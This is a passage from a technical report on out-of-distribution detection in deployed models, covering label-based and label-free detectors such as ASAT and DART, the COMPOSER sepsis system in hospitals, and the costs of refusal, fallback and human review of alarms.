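The method seems to need about 354 OOD examples, whatever share of inputs they make up. If one input in 1,000 were OOD, the expert would have to label about 354,000 inputs to find them. At 30 seconds each, this would take nearly 3,000 hours. For a service with a million requests a day, checking 20% of accepted inputs would then add almost 200,000 labels a day. The operator could check a smaller share, but each OOD input found that way would get more weight in the estimate, making the estimate less certain.

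A change in normal traffic can raise the number of false alarms, but it doesn't affect the share of OOD inputs missed. That share can change when a new kind of OOD input appears, and estimates based on old labels then become misleading. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also tested a version that uses only the most recent OOD examples. When it kept only a few examples, the detector picked up the change sooner, but it had to send more normal inputs to the expert because it had less data to estimate from.

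*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the labelled OOD inputs to retrain the scoring function. On OpenOOD's image sets, retraining let the detector accept more normal images within the same limit on missed OOD images. The guarantee applies to a version that estimates misses only from inputs labelled after the current scoring function was trained, so every update requires new labels. When the OOD data change, the detector can exceed the limit until it adapts.

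### A detector that follows the drift without labels

Expert labels are expensive, so another approach is to let the detector adapt to unlabelled traffic. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, present DART, an image detector that keeps a running average representation, or prototype, of the inputs it considers ID and another of those it considers OOD. It works in batches:

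1. **Make a first guess.** DART computes the maximum softmax probability of every image in the first batch and splits the batch into two groups where the scores separate best. The average representation of each group becomes its prototype.
2. **Score the next batch.** DART measures the distance from each image to the ID prototype, $d_{\text{ID}}$, and to the OOD prototype, $d_{\text{OOD}}$. The detector score, written so that a high value means OOD, is

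$$s(x)=\frac{d_{\text{ID}}}{d_{\text{ID}}+d_{\text{OOD}}}$$

3. **Update the prototypes.** DART splits the new batch by this score, drops images that lie unusually far from their prototype, and averages the rest of each group. The updated prototype is 80% the old one and 20% the new average.
4. **Check for a swap.** Every tenth batch, DART uses maximum softmax probability again to test whether the two prototypes have changed places, and swaps them back if so.

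For example, an image at a distance of 3 from the ID prototype and 1 from the OOD prototype scores 0.75. DART computes this score at several layers of the network and averages the results, because blur and noise affect different layers.

DART needs very little memory or computation. For a ResNet-50, it stores two prototypes for each of five layers, a total of 9,680 numbers (0.04 MB). For a batch of 200 images, it adds 0.29 billion floating-point operations, about 0.02% of the network's own forward pass. In the same comparison, nearest-neighbour search needs a 10.5 GB bank and adds 64% to the computation.

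Lee and colleagues tested DART on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at the highest of five severity levels. They corrupted ID and OOD images in the same way, just as bad weather would affect everything a camera sees. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaged over five OOD sets. DART's result on clean images comes from a separate test of its settings.

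| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.844 | 0.617 |
| ASH, without scaling | 0.934 | 0.637 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.881 | 0.588 |
| Mahalanobis, single layer | 0.890 | 0.222 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.929 | 0.759 |
| ODIN | 0.732 | 0.865 |
| DART | 0.954 | 0.874 |

The single-layer Mahalanobis score ranked the corrupted ID image as more anomalous than the corrupted OOD image in 78% of pairings. It measures distance from clean training data, which is a poor reference when every image is corrupted. (Zhang and colleagues' milder test, which altered only the ID images, also lowered AUROC.) The normalisation in Mahalanobis++ prevented much of the damage. ODIN nearly matched DART on corrupted images but did badly on clean ones and takes far more computation.

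DART's average also hides large differences between test sets. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on corrupted images of scenes, plants and animals, but 0.59 on the difficult ImageNet-O set, where Mahalanobis++ scored 0.77.

The main weakness of these tests is that half the images in every batch were OOD. DART needs OOD images to find its OOD prototype, and live traffic may contain very few. With photographs of plants and animals as OOD data, AUROC fell from 0.965 when half of each batch was OOD to 0.939 at a fifth and 0.703 at a tenth.

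Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly. AUROC then reached 0.962 with 10% OOD images and 0.892 with 1%. But those batches contain 500 OOD images, and an operator who could collect them in advance would already know a lot about which OOD inputs to expect.

If one input in 1,000 were OOD, about four out of five batches of 200 would contain none. DART would still split each of these batches into two groups, so its OOD prototype would become an average of slightly unusual normal inputs. Even with the slower updates, half of the original prototype would be replaced after 14 batches. Lee and colleagues did not test OOD shares this low.

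DART can also fail completely when its assumption that ID and OOD images share the same conditions is wrong. When the ID images had the most severe corruption and the OOD images had a milder one, AUROC fell below 0.01, so the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Lee and colleagues consider such a mismatch unlikely within one environment. Because DART changes its scoring rule with every batch, the standard conformal guarantee doesn't apply to its alarms.

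### What happened in a hospital

Few published studies follow an OOD detector in daily use. The most informative ones found for this report concern COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER handles unfamiliar patients. It compares a patient's representation with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the patient resembles neither group closely enough, it reports the case as "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score.

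In records of 515,720 patients from two healthcare systems, COMPOSER made over six million predictions, repeated throughout each patient's stay. It marked about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis as indeterminate, and 8% for patients with sepsis. It raised 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than baseline models. In one intensive care group, that meant about 0.9 false alarms an hour for every 20 beds instead of 5.9. COMPOSER also processes its inputs differently from the baseline network, so rejecting unfamiliar cases may not account for the whole reduction.

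Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, studied COMPOSER in use at two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before its introduction with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The system sent nurses an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses answered about 55% of alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and closed 5.9% without a response.

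After the alerts were introduced, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 11.4% expected from the earlier trend. That is about 22 more survivors in five months. But the study was not randomised and had no comparison group from the same period, and the fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two sites. Boussina and colleagues also did not assess how alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

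These results show that a system with an OOD detector can run in a busy hospital without giving staff too many alerts. How much the detector contributed is unclear, because the results cover sepsis alerts, not indeterminate cases. The detector here suppressed alarms instead of raising them, which keeps the workload low but leaves some patients without a risk score.

Other hospitals provide little evidence to compare with this. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice, and note that few accounts of practical monitoring exist. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology and What Challenges Do They Face?*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, often because their projects were still at an early stage. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service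 (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on methods such as informal feedback and incident reports.

### What to do with an alarm

The table compares the consequences of refusing flagged requests, passing them to a fallback model and having a person review them. The scenario is a million requests a day, one in 1,000 of them OOD, and a detector that catches 95% of the OOD requests. It assumes that the fallback model uses ten times as much computation as the main one and that a person needs one minute to review each alarm.

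| | 5% of normal requests flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 50,900 | 1,949 |
| Refusal: normal requests turned away | 49,950 | 999 |
| Fallback model: added computation | 51% | 2% |
| Human review: working time a day | 848 hours | 32 hours |

Refusing flagged requests takes almost no computation, but every false alarm turns away a user with a normal request. At the 5% false-alarm rate, refusal makes sense only if answering an OOD request does at least 53 times as much harm as refusing a normal one. At the 0.1% rate, answering an OOD request only needs to do about as much harm as refusing a normal one.

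When a detector wrongly flags a normal request, a fallback model can still answer it, so the false alarm mostly adds computation. The fallback helps with OOD requests only if it handles them better than the main model, and a larger model trained on similar data may not. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction* describes a hospital system that adds a language model to COMPOSER. When COMPOSER's risk score falls in an uncertain range, the language model assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis. COMPOSER still rejects OOD cases separately, so this fallback handles uncertain predictions for in-distribution patients.

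Human review can correct mistakes and produce the labels that feedback methods need. But it delays the answer, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop paying attention. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM)* warns that verifying every AI result adds to doctors' workload, when the software was supposed to make them more efficient.

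Reviewers also need to know what to do with an unfamiliar case. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest separating out cases with a lot of missing data, since a doctor could order more laboratory tests for those patients. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month, so the hospital can retrain the model on its current patients if the share rises.
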